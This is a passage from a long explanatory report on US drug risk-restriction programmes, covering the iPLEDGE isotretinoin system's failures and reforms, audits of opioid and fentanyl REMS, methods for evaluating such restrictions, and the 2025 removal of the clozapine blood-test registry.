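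Even routine maintenance could interrupt treatment. When the website went down for a weekend in March 2018, patients whose authorisation was due to expire in those two days had to collect the drug by Friday night or go back to their doctor and start the authorisation again.

A much longer interruption began in December 2021. Until then, pharmacists could get authorisations through a "switch", an electronic link like the one that joined the Xyrem programmes. The firm that ran the switch decided to stop supporting iPLEDGE, so the manufacturers moved everyone's data to a new administrator's database. They shut the system down for the weekend of 11 December and reopened it on Monday the 13th.

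The data did not merge properly, and many users could not log in without help from the call centre. Calls increased and waits grew long. Two other changes that day added to the load. Pharmacists could no longer use the switch, so they all had to get authorisations from the website or call centre. Doctors had to log in and confirm a new risk category for each current patient, because the manufacturers had reduced the categories from three to two: patients who can get pregnant and patients who cannot.

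The FDA proposed two temporary fixes, but the manufacturers said they could not put either in place quickly. Instead, they built a tool that let doctors email patients a login link. On 14 January 2022, a month after the launch, the manufacturers reported that most users had access again, and the FDA said that much work remained.

Every patient on isotretinoin depended on the same database, including men, who could not become pregnant. When the database failed, pharmacists had no other way to confirm that a patient had met the conditions, so treatment stopped even for patients who had met them. The FDA could urge the companies to fix it quickly and was considering what else it could do, but it did not run the system and could not repair it.

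### Loosening the checks, 2023 to 2026

Two FDA advisory committees met in March 2023 to discuss how to reduce the burden of iPLEDGE. On 30 November the agency told the manufacturers to make five changes:

1. Stop requiring a specially certified laboratory for pregnancy tests.
2. Let doctors accept home tests during and after treatment, though not before it.
3. End the 19-day lockout, so that a patient who misses her window can take another test immediately.
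4. Stop collecting the outcome of every pregnancy in the registry.
5. Require doctors to document counselling for patients who cannot become pregnant only once, at enrolment, and no longer every month.

Patients were already using home tests. The FDA had relaxed some REMS requirements during the COVID-19 emergency, and when that relief was about to end in October 2023, it announced that it would not object to home tests or uncertified laboratories. This was enforcement discretion, an agency's announced decision not to enforce an existing rule. It covered only the testing rules, so the lockout and the monthly paperwork for men stayed in force until the manufacturers could change the programme.

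The changes took much longer than planned. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on the iPLEDGE REMS* gave the companies six months to submit a proposal and the agency six months to review it, so approval was expected around the end of 2024. The FDA approved the changes on 9 February 2026, to take effect 180 days later, on 8 August. According to the FDA's *Implementation for iPLEDGE REMS Modifications Delayed Until November* (2026), the agency then moved the date to 15 November so that the system's operators could do more testing and patients would not lose access. The caution was reasonable after the failure of 2021, but it kept in place a lockout that the agency had ordered the companies to remove almost three years earlier.

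Notices from before 15 November show only what was planned. On 22 October, NCPA's *Stay up to date on isotretinoin REMS program* (2026) was still asking pharmacies to read a letter from iPLEDGE and check that their responsible pharmacist was up to date. It remains unconfirmed whether the new system started on time and whether users could log in.

The NCPA told each trained pharmacist who uses iPLEDGE to set up a personal account by phoning the contact centre. For patients who cannot become pregnant, the pharmacist must now enter the prescriber's identification number so that the system can confirm the prescriber's certification. These patients no longer have to collect the drug within 30 days, but if one never collects it, the pharmacy must cancel the authorisation and return the capsules to stock.

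Home tests make cheating easier. Barbieri describes patients showing a test marked with their name and the date, which a patient could fake with somebody else's test. The FDA requires prescribers who allow home tests to set up procedures against misreading and falsification, but lets them decide what those procedures are. The extra risk is probably small if the Kaiser results hold elsewhere, since more testing there did not reduce exposures. The most common reason for an exposure was a failure to use two contraceptive methods, which even a genuine test cannot prevent. Tests before treatment must take place in a medical setting, so the stricter check applies when detecting a pregnancy can prevent an exposure altogether.

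The change to the pregnancy registry will leave doctors and patients with less to report, but researchers will learn less about the outcomes of pregnancies that iPLEDGE failed to prevent. There was already little evidence on the programme, and the FDA was removing a source of it at the same time as it relaxed the checks.

Barbieri wanted the FDA to go further. He suggested cutting the 30-day wait before treatment to about 14 days, which he said would still reliably rule out pregnancy, particularly for women with long-acting contraception. He also asked for a website that works for patients with limited English, and for more openness from the manufacturers.

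The FDA has begun to apply the same approach to other drugs that cause birth defects. In November 2026 it required changes to the programmes for thalidomide, lenalidomide and pomalidomide, according to OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026). Some patients will be able to take pregnancy tests at home if their provider tells them to, and the programmes will drop certain patient surveys.

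### Britain's second prescriber

In 2023 Britain began requiring two independent prescribers to agree that no other treatment would work before a patient under 18 could start isotretinoin. This check relies on a second professional's judgment, whereas iPLEDGE relies on a database. British regulators were also worried about the drug's possible effects on mental health and sexual function, which no laboratory test can rule out in advance.

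Britain's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), reviewed the effect of the 2023 measures and surveyed dermatology services in October 2025. On the advice of the Commission on Human Medicines, an expert body, it dropped the requirement for a second prescriber in January 2026. The MHRA's *Isotretinoin* says the new approach should support patients' access to treatment and help the agency monitor prescribing better.

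Under the new rules, a single prescriber confirms on a two-page form that isotretinoin is right for the patient and that no other suitable treatment would be effective. The patient confirms that she understands what the drug is for and that she can ask for a second opinion. The British Association of Dermatologists has made a video about the risks and, from 2026, is due to audit how clinics follow the safety measures. The pregnancy prevention programme and the mental health checks before and during treatment remain in place.

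Unlike a second prescriber, an audit cannot stop a bad prescription from going out. But it can show that one clinic prescribes far more freely than others, which two colleagues who routinely approve each other's patients would be unlikely to report. It also does not make every teenager wait for a second specialist. The switch took effect as soon as the MHRA announced it, because no central database had to be rebuilt first.

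## Measuring whether a restriction works and what it costs

The audits due in British dermatology clinics can show whether doctors follow the isotretinoin rules. They cannot show how many birth defects the rules prevent, or how many teenagers with severe acne go without treatment. Judging a restriction takes four kinds of measurement:

- Harm: how many users the product injures, out of how many who use it.
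- Compliance: whether people carry out the required steps, such as enrolling or taking a test.
- Knowledge: whether doctors, pharmacists and patients understand the risk.
- Lost access: how many suitable patients get the product late or never get it.

A restriction is supposed to reduce harm without reducing access too much. Compliance and knowledge matter only if they help achieve that, but sponsors mostly report on them because they are easiest to measure. A sponsor's database already lists who has enrolled, and a few hundred doctors will answer a questionnaire for a fee. Injuries are harder to count because they are rare, the sponsor doesn't see them happen, and doctors may never report them. Patients who give up before enrolling don't appear in the database.

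### Two audits by the inspector general

The HHS Office of Inspector General (2013), the health department's internal watchdog, examined the latest sponsor assessments of 49 programmes in *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety*. The auditors did not judge the programmes themselves. They counted the verdicts of the FDA's own reviewers:

| Strictest part of the programme | Programmes | Met all goals | Unclear or no verdict | Missed at least one goal |
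|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication guide | 11 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Communication plan | 19 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Binding conditions (ETASU) | 19 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| All | 49 | 7 | 21 | 21 |

Seven out of 49 is a poor result, but the other 42 programmes may still have protected patients. A programme with several goals did not count as a success if it fell short on any one of them, which may partly explain why the strictest programmes did worst. Most of the failures also concerned awareness of the risks. Among the 21 programmes that did not meet their goals, patients' awareness was a problem in 14 and prescribers' awareness in 12.

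The FDA asked for survey results in all 49 cases, and 40 sponsors supplied them. But in a 2012 paper the agency listed the weaknesses of such surveys, including small samples, unrepresentative respondents and the lack of an objective standard for how much people should know.

Almost half of the assessments (23 of 49) lacked information that the FDA had requested. One sponsor did not report how many pharmacies it had barred for breaking the rules, or how much of the drug it had shipped compared with patients' orders. An evaluator would need those figures to spot drugs leaving the restricted supply. FDA reviewers recommended, in only 6 of the 23 cases, telling the sponsor that its assessment was incomplete. The agency could not punish the omissions, because its assessment plans are requests that the law does not make enforceable. Of the 22 deficiencies found in earlier reviews, 19 were still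 there at the next review.

A second audit, *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020), covered two opioid programmes. The larger one, for long-acting opioids such as extended-release oxycodone, began in 2012 to reduce addiction, overdose and death. Its main tool was voluntary training for prescribers, which manufacturers paid for through grants to education providers. The programme had trained 88,316 prescribers by the third deadline, against a target of 192,000.

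The FDA reviewed the manufacturers' reports too slowly for them to learn much from its criticism. In July 2016, more than a year after receiving one report, it told the manufacturers to find better data. Their next report was due five weeks later, and they used the same methods. In 2018 the FDA changed the goal from reducing harm to educating health care providers. The manufacturers can more easily show success under the new goal, but a programme could meet it in full even if overdoses rose.

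### The fentanyl programme

The second opioid programme was much stricter. It covered fast-acting fentanyl lozenges, tablets, films and sprays, which are absorbed through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA approved them for sudden flares of pain in cancer patients who already take other opioids around the clock. Such patients are "opioid-tolerant", which the programme defines as taking the equivalent of at least 60 milligrams of oral morphine a day for a week or longer. Any dose of fentanyl can stop the breathing of someone who isn't opioid-tolerant.

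From March 2012, prescribers and pharmacists had to complete training before they could handle these products, and patients had to enrol and sign an agreement with their doctor. Wholesalers could ship only to enrolled pharmacies. After five years the programme had enrolled 8,151 prescribers, 42,665 pharmacies and 42,164 patients.

The public learned how the fentanyl REMS had performed because researchers at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere obtained 4,877 pages of FDA records under the Freedom of Information Act. *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy for Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl Products* (Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, 2019) analysed those records. In the manufacturers' surveys of prescribers, 87.4 percent of respondents knew after one year that patients without opioid tolerance must not take these products, and 91.8 percent knew after five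 years. Both results were above the 65 percent threshold that the FDA and the manufacturers had agreed to treat as adequate. But only about 6 percent of the prescribers contacted had responded before the surveys closed, and nobody checked whether they resembled the rest.

The results from insurance claims were very different. In December 2015 the manufacturers reported that 12,916 of 25,322 patients on fast-acting fentanyl, or 51 percent, had not been opioid-tolerant. A year later they reported rates for individual products, which ranged from 34.6 to 55.4 percent. The HHS Office of Inspector General cites 42 percent from the 2015 report, for patients receiving their first fentanyl prescription. The 51 and 42 percent figures may cover different groups of patients, but even the lower one means that thousands of people received a drug the programme was meant to keep from them.

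Insurance claims can overstate the problem, because a patient who paid cash for earlier opioids looks as if they had taken none. That could explain some of the gap between the surveys and the claims, but hardly all of it, since many doctors knew the rule and prescribed anyway.

### What the manufacturers and the FDA knew

The first warning came from a survey reported in December 2013, in which 39.4 percent of prescribers said they gave fast-acting fentanyl to patients with chronic pain that was not from cancer. This was legal, because American doctors may prescribe a drug for uses that the FDA has not approved, but it contradicted the training. The FDA asked the manufacturers to add a question about the reasons, and asked again after they left it out of the next survey. When doctors answered it, they said mainly that the drug worked, that it worked fast, or that other drugs had failed, and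 more training would not have changed those opinions.

A year before the five-year survey, 34.2 percent of doctors admitted prescribing outside the label. In the five-year survey, the manufacturers asked doctors what the label allowed instead of what they prescribed, and 18.4 percent answered incorrectly. Because the two surveys asked different questions, the lower figure is not evidence that prescribing improved.

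The FDA had also weakened one of the programme's few checks on tolerance. Doctors originally signed a form that said "My patient is opioid tolerant". After manufacturers and some doctors complained that this restricted clinical judgment, the FDA required doctors to declare only that they understood the definition of tolerance. A false statement about a patient could have been grounds for removing a doctor from the programme, but a doctor could sign the new statement truthfully and then ignore the definition.

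The agency asked for an analysis of claims in August 2015, more than three years after the programme began. After seeing the 51 percent figure, it asked for a more detailed analysis. In December 2017 it concluded that the programme was "not meeting its overall goal or most of the objectives" and asked the manufacturers to check their method of identifying tolerant patients. Rollman and colleagues found that the agency usually took eight to ten months to respond.

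The manufacturers could suspend or remove doctors who broke the programme's rules. In August 2014 the FDA asked them to track prescribing to patients without tolerance, and a later version of their rules listed it as a violation. They looked for violations in call-centre reports, routine programme reports and the enrolment database. Up to and including the five-year report, they reported none of this kind and removed nobody for it. The claims analysis they sent to the FDA was an aggregate, so it showed how common the problem was but not which doctors were responsible. The manufacturers also earned money from each of these prescriptions. In May 2019 a federal jury convicted executives of the company behind one of the products, a spray called Subsys, of bribing practitioners to prescribe it for unapproved uses.

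Data on injuries were worse than the data on prescribing. The manufacturers' 2015 report listed 291 deaths associated with fast-acting fentanyl, and up to 57 percent of them may have involved unapproved uses. The FDA's analysis found that rates of abuse, adjusted for the number of prescriptions, had risen since the programme started. Neither finding proves that the programme failed to save lives, because nobody knows how many people would have died without it.

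The FDA had received seven assessments of the programme by the time outside advisers met in August 2018. In March 2019, a month after the study by Rollman and colleagues appeared, the agency announced that doctors would have to document a patient's opioid tolerance with every prescription for use outside hospital (Brennan 2019, *FDA Takes First Steps to Modify TIRF REMS Program*). A registry would track the patients. These changes address the right failure because they require evidence about the patient, whereas the old programme required evidence about the doctor's training. However, the new goals no longer mention prescribing "only to appropriate patients", and the inspector general worried that doctors would take the omission as approval for treating other kinds of pain.

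### Separating the restriction's effect from other changes

If half the patients lacked tolerance, the programme missed its goal, but it may still have lowered the share of such patients. To estimate that effect, an evaluator needs something to compare the restricted drug with.

The simplest way to measure a restriction's effect is to compare outcomes before and after it, but other things change too. Manufacturers of long-acting opioids reported that prescribing and injuries had both fallen under their programme, but the FDA found that both had been falling before it began. Regulators also tend to act after a bad year, and the next year would often be better by chance alone. A new programme can also change how many injuries people report, as probably happened with pregnancies among isotretinoin users in 2006.

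An interrupted time series deals with the first of these problems by projecting the earlier trend forward and looking for a break when the restriction starts. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl Prescribing* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to the fentanyl programme, using Medicare prescriptions from 2010 to 2014. The research team included an FDA employee.

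Before the programme, an average of 30 percent of first fentanyl prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. The share dropped by about six percentage points when the programme began and kept falling. Total prescribing dropped by 27 percent at first. About a year later it began to climb back to nearly its old level as sales of Subsys grew, though fewer doctors were by then writing the prescriptions.

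This is the best evidence that the programme did some good. It doesn't contradict the 51 percent figure, partly because the two analyses define tolerance differently. The manufacturers looked for a sufficient daily dose in the seven days before the fentanyl prescription. Fleischman and colleagues used a looser definition, counting patients as tolerant if their average dose was high enough over any of several periods, from one week to 90 days, which makes the share of unsuitable patients lower. It is fair to conclude that the programme reduced unsafe prescribing but left a great deal of it in place.

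Evaluators can also compare the restricted drug with a similar drug that has lighter rules. Fleischman and colleagues compared fentanyl with all opioids and found no sudden drop in the wider group in March 2012, so a general change in attitudes to opioids probably does not explain the drop in fentanyl. They warn, though, that the two groups differed in level and trend before the programme, which can bias the result.

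Other opioids whose labels require tolerance would be a closer match. *Assessment of Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing of Opioid Analgesics Requiring Prior Opioid Tolerance* covers 153,385 episodes of treatment with such drugs, and more than half of the patients had no sign of tolerance in their records. The paper raises concerns mainly about certain extended-release opioids, for which training was voluntary. If a similar share of patients in the strict fentanyl programme were unsuitable, its extra conditions may have added little. That inference is weak because the fentanyl studies used different data and definitions.

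Using a comparison drug can introduce another bias. If a restriction pushes the riskiest patients onto the comparison drug, injuries fall for the restricted drug and rise for the comparison drug. The restriction then appears to work even if the total number of injuries has not changed. Counting injuries across both drugs guards against this.

A third design is to lift or impose a condition in some places before others, ideally in random order, and compare the places at each stage. National events then affect both the places that have changed and those that haven't. The economists who studied prescription databases could do something like this because states adopted the duty to check at different times. But if clinics volunteer to go first, the early group will probably be better run than the rest. Patients may also travel to places with easier rules, and doctors may keep their old habits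 after a condition ends, which makes removing it look safer than it is. The FDA usually changes a REMS for the whole country on a single date, which rules out this comparison.

### Rare harms and small programmes

Even a perfect design fails if there are too few users. Suppose a drug causes a serious injury in a fraction *p* of its users, independently of one another. The chance that *n* users all escape injury is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

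(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is close to e^(−*np*). Taking logarithms gives *np* ≈ 3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With 10,000 users and no injuries, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, or about 1 in 3,300. A rate of 1 in 5,000, for example, would produce two injuries among 10,000 users on average, but none about 14 percent of the time. Ruling out that rate takes 15,000 users without an injury.

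A drug for a rare disease might have only 500 new users a year, so 750 people will have used it by the first required assessment at 18 months. If none has been injured, the sponsor can rule out only injury rates above 1 in 250. Ruling out rates above 1 in 5,000 would take 30 years without an injury. These figures also assume that the sponsor hears of every injury. If it hears of only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

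A clean record also doesn't show that the restriction prevented anything. If the true injury rate were 1 in 5,000 without a restriction, there would still be an 86 percent chance that none of 750 users would be injured. By the usual standards of statistical power, showing that a restriction had halved that rate would take roughly 235,000 users before it and as many after, which is more than most restricted drugs will ever have.

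A small programme therefore needs to measure something more common than the injury but closely connected to it. In the fast-acting fentanyl programme, deaths were too few and too poorly recorded to evaluate the programme, but a sample of a few hundred patients would have shown that around half lacked opioid tolerance. The measure has to describe the patient's exposure to danger. Signed forms and correct survey answers were also plentiful, but they wrongly suggested that the programme was working.

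Sponsors of similar drugs can pool their data to get larger numbers, as the fentanyl and long-acting opioid manufacturers did. But the inspector general pointed out that a combined figure can hide one dangerous product among several safer ones. The FDA had to ask for separate figures to find out whether a single fentanyl product was causing the problem.

### Staff time and lost access

The burdens of a restriction are less well documented than its failures. Most programmes now have binding conditions that take up clinics' or pharmacies' time, but the FDA records on the fentanyl programme contained no measurement of its burden on anyone.

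Some of the evidence is anecdotal. A former hospital pharmacist, testifying to the FDA for the research group NCHR, said that some orders for REMS drugs took an hour or more to process. She might have more than 300 medication orders to check in an eight-hour shift, or about a minute and a half for each, so one slow REMS order would take up the time for more than 35 others. She added that staff under that pressure may not always follow the requirements, so the burden can also reduce the protection. Her example describes only the slow orders, but a hospital could find the average by timing a sample.

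Researchers can use prescription records to detect lost access if they look at patients for whom the drug is suitable. Fleischman and colleagues found that when the fentanyl programme began, prescriptions fell by 27 percent both among patients without cancer, whose use the programme was meant to reduce, and among patients with cancer. The paperwork seems to have deterred both groups equally. Some of the cancer patients may have lacked tolerance or done well on another painkiller, so part of the fall in their prescriptions may not have been a loss. To measure the loss, researchers would have to follow the patients who stopped and ask what they took instead, how long they waited and how much pain they were in.

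The FDA also gave burden as its reason for rejecting the inspector general's advice to make training compulsory for all opioid prescribers. It said this would require a restrictive programme like the one for fentanyl, but much larger, and might keep patients from getting pain relief. The programme would indeed have been much larger, since in the Medicare data 8,619 clinicians prescribed fast-acting fentanyl over five years, while about two million prescribed some opioid. But the FDA was weighing burden against benefit without having measured the burden of the fentanyl programme, and it had not managed to measure the benefit of either programme.

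Congress originally required a yearly review that was supposed to cover such burdens. By the end of 2011, the FDA had completed only one, for isotretinoin, although it had approved binding conditions for 32 drugs. At the advisory meeting on isotretinoin, FDA and industry representatives said they lacked data on how many people had used the drug before the restrictions, which made it hard to tell how many had gone without it since. A sponsor can collect this baseline cheaply in the months before a restriction starts, but may be unable to reconstruct it afterwards.

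## Loosening or ending a restriction: clozapine

Clozapine treats schizophrenia in people who haven't responded to other drugs, but it can destroy neutrophils, white blood cells that fight infection. From 1989, American patients could get it only if they had regular blood tests. The FDA formally ended this requirement in June 2025, after nearly ten years of not fully enforcing its latest version.

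Roughly a fifth to a third of people with schizophrenia do not respond adequately to ordinary antipsychotics. In the trial behind clozapine's approval, 30 percent of such patients improved on clozapine within six weeks, compared with 4 percent on an older drug. A later two-year trial followed 956 people at high risk of suicide. Of those on clozapine, 24 percent attempted suicide or needed hospital care to prevent an attempt, compared with 32 percent of those on the antipsychotic olanzapine. The FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, reports both results. No other drug is approved for either use, so a patient who cannot get clozapine has no equally good substitute.

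### No blood test, no drug

In 1975, six months after clozapine went on sale in Finland, 17 patients there developed agranulocytosis, an almost complete loss of the white blood cells called neutrophils, and 8 of them died. Several countries withdrew the drug, according to Preusch, Hill and colleagues' *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (2026). Doctors now usually call the condition severe neutropenia and define it as fewer than 500 neutrophils per microlitre of blood. A count of 1,500 or more is normal for most people.

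When the FDA approved clozapine in 1989, the label listed an estimated 1.3 percent risk of developing agranulocytosis within a year. That figure came from 15 cases among 1,743 American trial patients. Of 112 cases reported worldwide by the end of 1986, 35 percent had been fatal.

The FDA therefore made the supply of clozapine depend on testing. Patients had a blood test before their first dose, then one every week for as long as they took the drug and for four weeks afterwards. Pharmacies dispensed only small amounts at a time, so a patient who skipped a test soon ran out. Sandoz, the original maker, at first sold the drug only with its own blood-testing service. If a patient's white blood cell count fell too low, the doctor interrupted treatment, ideally before an infection started. Patients who had developed agranulocytosis could never take clozapine again, and a national registry kept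 track of them.

The strongest evidence for this system came from the registry. In a 1998 paper, Gilbert Honigfeld and colleagues reported on 99,502 patients from the registry's first five years. They counted 382 cases of agranulocytosis and 12 deaths, compared with the 995 cases and 149 deaths expected from earlier experience.

The fall in cases is less impressive than it looks. The 382 cases are 0.38 percent of everyone registered, including people who stopped the drug after a few weeks. A 1993 American study put the risk over a full year at 0.8 percent, much closer to the label's 1.3 percent. The fall in deaths is more convincing, because it is large and a weekly test gives doctors time to act before an infection. Better treatment of infections probably also reduced deaths. But patients had the tests and the registry together, so we cannot tell from Honigfeld's figures whether doctors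 would have tested just as often without a pharmacist checking.

### Fewer tests as treatment continues

The registry also produced evidence for relaxing the rule. In 1997 Novartis, which had taken over the drug from Sandoz, analysed data on 96,821 American patients. In the first six months of treatment there were 8.6 cases of severe neutropenia per 1,000 patient-years (1,000 patients treated for a year each, or the equivalent). The rate was 0.7 between six months and two years, and 0.2 after three and a half years, which was still dozens of times the rate in the general population.

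Novartis estimated that if all testing stopped after six months, the rate would be 3.6 per 1,000 patient-years. Two drugs already sold without compulsory blood tests had similar or higher rates (3 for sulfasalazine and at least 8 for ticlopidine). The FDA's outside advisers recommended making the tests optional after the first year, but the agency did not accept that. In 1998 it allowed testing every two weeks after six months, and in 2005, following another advisory meeting, every four weeks after a year, and those intervals still apply.

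More recent studies also find that most of the risk falls in the first 18 weeks. *Clozapine-Associated Neutropenia among People on Clozapine in Japan* found that, among people new to the drug, agranulocytosis was about 70 times as common in the first year as in the third. There were two cases in 11,361 patient-years after the second year.

A study of 6,488 American veterans is less reassuring. After removing cases with another likely cause, the researchers estimated that 0.37 percent of patients developed severe neutropenia in the first year and 0.98 percent within eight years. More than half of the eight-year risk came after the first year, even though the monthly risk was much lower by then. The eight-year estimate depends on few cases, and many of the veterans had other illnesses. Still, a low monthly risk adds up when patients may take a drug for decades, which is the best argument for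 continuing some tests.

### The registry that never fully worked

By 2008, generic competition had produced six separate programmes. A doctor or pharmacist had to enrol in the programme for each manufacturer's version of the drug, although the programmes shared a list of patients who must not take it again. In 2012 the FDA decided to combine them, and in September 2015 it approved a single REMS.

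At the same time, the FDA changed the medical rules to let doctors continue treatment at lower neutrophil counts and restart the drug after severe neutropenia if they judged the benefit worth the risk. It also set separate limits for people with benign ethnic neutropenia, a harmless condition of naturally low neutrophil counts that is common in people of African descent. The old limits had kept many African Americans off clozapine for no medical reason.

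Like iPLEDGE, the new REMS was supposed to authorise each supply separately, in this case only if an acceptable, up-to-date count was on file. A doctor could override a low count by recording that the benefits outweighed the risk.

The manufacturers had 90 days to move about 50,000 prescribers, 28,000 pharmacies and 90,000 patient records into the new system. The data transfer and the website both had problems, callers waited a long time for help, and many patients' treatment was disrupted. The FDA postponed its deadlines in November 2015. In August 2016 the manufacturers estimated that enforcing the rule on up-to-date tests would deny clozapine to 52 percent of patients. Some of those patients would have had a recent normal test that nobody had entered in the database.

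Refusing to dispense clozapine is especially dangerous because stopping it suddenly can bring on a psychotic episode. Patients who miss doses also have to restart at a lower dose, because returning to the full dose at once can cause fainting or a dangerously slow heartbeat. The FDA therefore never enforced the rule requiring an up-to-date blood test, even though the programme existed to ensure that testing. It did enforce patient enrolment from 2016 and certification of doctors and pharmacies from 2019.

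In 2021 the manufacturers hired a new administrator and, while preparing to transfer the data, found so many duplicate and incomplete records that they asked every doctor, pharmacy and patient to enrol again. The new system opened on 15 November and again disrupted treatment, a month before iPLEDGE failed in a similar way. According to a timeline the manufacturers presented to the FDA's advisers, the agency announced enforcement discretion four days later. From then on, pharmacies could dispense clozapine without using the REMS. By 2024 only about 65 percent of outpatients were taking part.

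The new system also damaged the safety data. Doctors were supposed to enter a count of 8,000 cells per microlitre as 8,000, but some typed 8 because laboratories often report the count in thousands, so the system recorded healthy patients as having severe neutropenia. Between 94 and 241 patients were recorded with counts that low in each of the five earlier reporting periods, compared with 5,467 in the first period after the change. The manufacturers then passed false cases on to the FDA's national database of side effects, where the FDA found 2,512 reports that were probably wrong and that the manufacturers had not corrected.

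The registry also did not show what happened to most of the patients who really were ill. In its last two reporting periods, doctors reported harm from neutropenia in 319 and 390 patients, but the manufacturers obtained some information about the outcome for only seven of them.

### The FDA's case for removal

The FDA began a full re-evaluation. It asked whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether doctors now understood it and whether they tested their patients. The agency could not answer any of these questions reliably from the REMS reports, so it used medical records, insurance claims and published research.

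The FDA concluded that the risk had not changed. Some campaigners argued that clozapine was no more dangerous to white cells than other antipsychotics, and a 2019 analysis of earlier studies had found no statistically significant difference. The FDA objected that this analysis mixed randomised trials with weaker studies and counted mild cases alongside severe ones. Its staff used only trials that counted severe neutropenia and estimated that the rate on clozapine was about six times the rate on other drugs, but the trials had so few patients that the true ratio could have been anywhere from 0.74 to 51. Better evidence came from Finland, where 1.37 percent of patients on clozapine developed severe neutropenia, compared with 0.13 percent on other antipsychotics. Of 398 Finnish patients with severe neutropenia, seven died within 30 days, four of whom were on clozapine.

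Treatment guidelines, reference works and psychiatric training now covered the risk, so doctors no longer depended on the REMS to learn about it. In surveys, about nine in ten certified prescribers understood the risk.

The results on testing were much worse. In one study, insurance claims showed a median of 2.1 tests a month in the first six months of treatment, when patients should have had about four. Only 63 percent of patients had a recorded test in the month before starting clozapine. Claims miss some tests, especially those done in hospitals that bill for care as a package, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap.

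A second set of claims data suggests that patients were tested less often as enforcement weakened. Among people starting clozapine after at least six months without it, the median number of tests a month early in treatment fell from 3.8 in 2010–2015 to 3.5 in 2015–2019 and 3.1 in 2020–2023. These figures leave out patients with no recorded tests. In a broader group of patients, the share without any rose from 16 to 22 percent over the same years. Weaker enforcement may not be the cause, because the pandemic kept people away from clinics in the last period and the mix of insurers changed. But this is the best evidence that the registry made some patients get tested, and it deserves more weight than it usually gets in accounts of the removal.

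The FDA decided to remove the REMS mainly because few patients seemed to be seriously harmed despite the missed tests. In the veterans study, for example, neutropenia from clozapine probably caused two deaths during patients' first course of treatment. This evidence was a better reason to end the pharmacy check than to end the tests, because most patients were still having some tests, and deaths outside hospital are easy to miss in insurance claims.

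The agency weighed this modest benefit against the number of people who went without the drug. About 148,000 Americans filled an outpatient prescription for clozapine in 2023, while between 814,000 and 1.2 million had schizophrenia that did not respond to other treatment. Among 3,407 veterans with schizophrenia or a related disorder who had attempted suicide, only 9 percent had received clozapine.

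The registry was only one cause of this under-use. Clozapine can also cause seizures, heart inflammation and fatal bowel obstruction, and many doctors have little experience with it. The number of patients rose from about 130,000 in 2020 to 147,000 in 2023, mostly after the FDA stopped enforcing the REMS, but there had already been 142,000 in 2016. If the registry had been the main obstacle, ending enforcement should have led to a larger increase.

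### From the vote to the formal end

Two FDA advisory committees met jointly on 19 November 2024. Patients, relatives and doctors described treatment interruptions that they blamed on the programme. *FDA Panel Votes Against Key Provisions Of Clozapine REMS* reports that the members then voted 14 to 1 that doctors did not need to document blood counts and pharmacies did not need to verify them. By the same margin, they voted that compulsory education was unnecessary. The members generally agreed that patients should still have the tests.

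Advisory votes do not bind the FDA, but it acted on these within about three months. On 24 February 2025 it announced that it no longer expected anyone to take part in the REMS and had told the manufacturers to eliminate it. The programme still existed legally while the companies and the agency revised its documents and the label, so the FDA was again using enforcement discretion, this time with a promise to remove the REMS permanently. The REMS formally ended on 13 June.

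Enrolment of doctors, pharmacies and patients ended with the programme. Doctors no longer send in test results, and pharmacists no longer have to check them before dispensing. Wholesalers can supply pharmacies that never enrolled. The boxed warning on the label and the recommended testing schedule remain. Patients also get a new medication guide, which the FDA considers sufficient together with the rest of the label.

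In practice, a doctor can now depart from the blood-test schedule without the pharmacy withholding the drug. Kuntz (2025) notes in *FDA Officially Eliminates Clozapine REMS* that the prescriber alone now decides whether clozapine suits a patient. The article also calls the change a "revocation of bloodwork monitoring", which could lead readers to think that the tests themselves are no longer needed.

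### Disagreement about the remaining tests

The registry had support beyond the lone dissenting votes. In a survey of doctors who had prescribed clozapine, 64 percent of the 196 respondents said the benefits of certification outweighed its drawbacks, and 68 percent said the same of the blood-test rules. Yet 60 percent reported frequent delays because of the tests. The survey left out doctors who did not prescribe clozapine, some of whom may have avoided it because of the paperwork. The manufacturers told the FDA's advisers that the programme let participants document that they were following the rules.

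Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Elimination of the Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy for Clozapine* (2025), a consumer newsletter article, urges caution with the drug but does not call for the registry's return. It advises patients to take clozapine only under a clinician experienced in serious mental illness and to follow the full testing schedule. It overstates one result from the veterans study. A rate of 9.6 cases per 1,000 patient-years during the first three months means that about 0.24 percent of patients were affected in that time, not the "slightly less than 1%" the article reports.

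Many specialists think the FDA should have gone further. In *Clozapine Monitoring in the Post-REMS World*, Meyer and Rubio (2025) argue that little evidence supports monthly tests for life, and that the tests may lead patients to refuse the drug or stop taking it. They suggest that a doctor who stops testing a long-term patient should record the reasons and the patient's agreement. ASCP, a professional society for specialists in psychiatric drugs, recommends a more gradual approach, in which doctors follow the label for at least the first year where feasible, then consider testing less often, and consider stopping after two years.

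Other countries have relaxed their blood-testing schedules. Since 2022 Chile has let doctors test stable patients every 56 days after the first year, and European regulators now allow yearly tests after two years without neutropenia. Adopting either schedule would have been less drastic for the United States than abolishing the registry, and would have spared long-term patients many more blood tests. The FDA instead abolished the registry without changing the recommended schedule, so the patients with the least to gain from testing are still advised to have as many tests as before.

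### Prescribing since the removal

Preusch and colleagues studied 201,335 adults with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, using records from 62 American health care organisations. The average monthly rate of new clozapine prescriptions rose from 9.86 per 10,000 patients before March 2025 to 14.99 afterwards. The rate climbed steadily, without a sudden jump in March, and reached 26.45 in April 2026.

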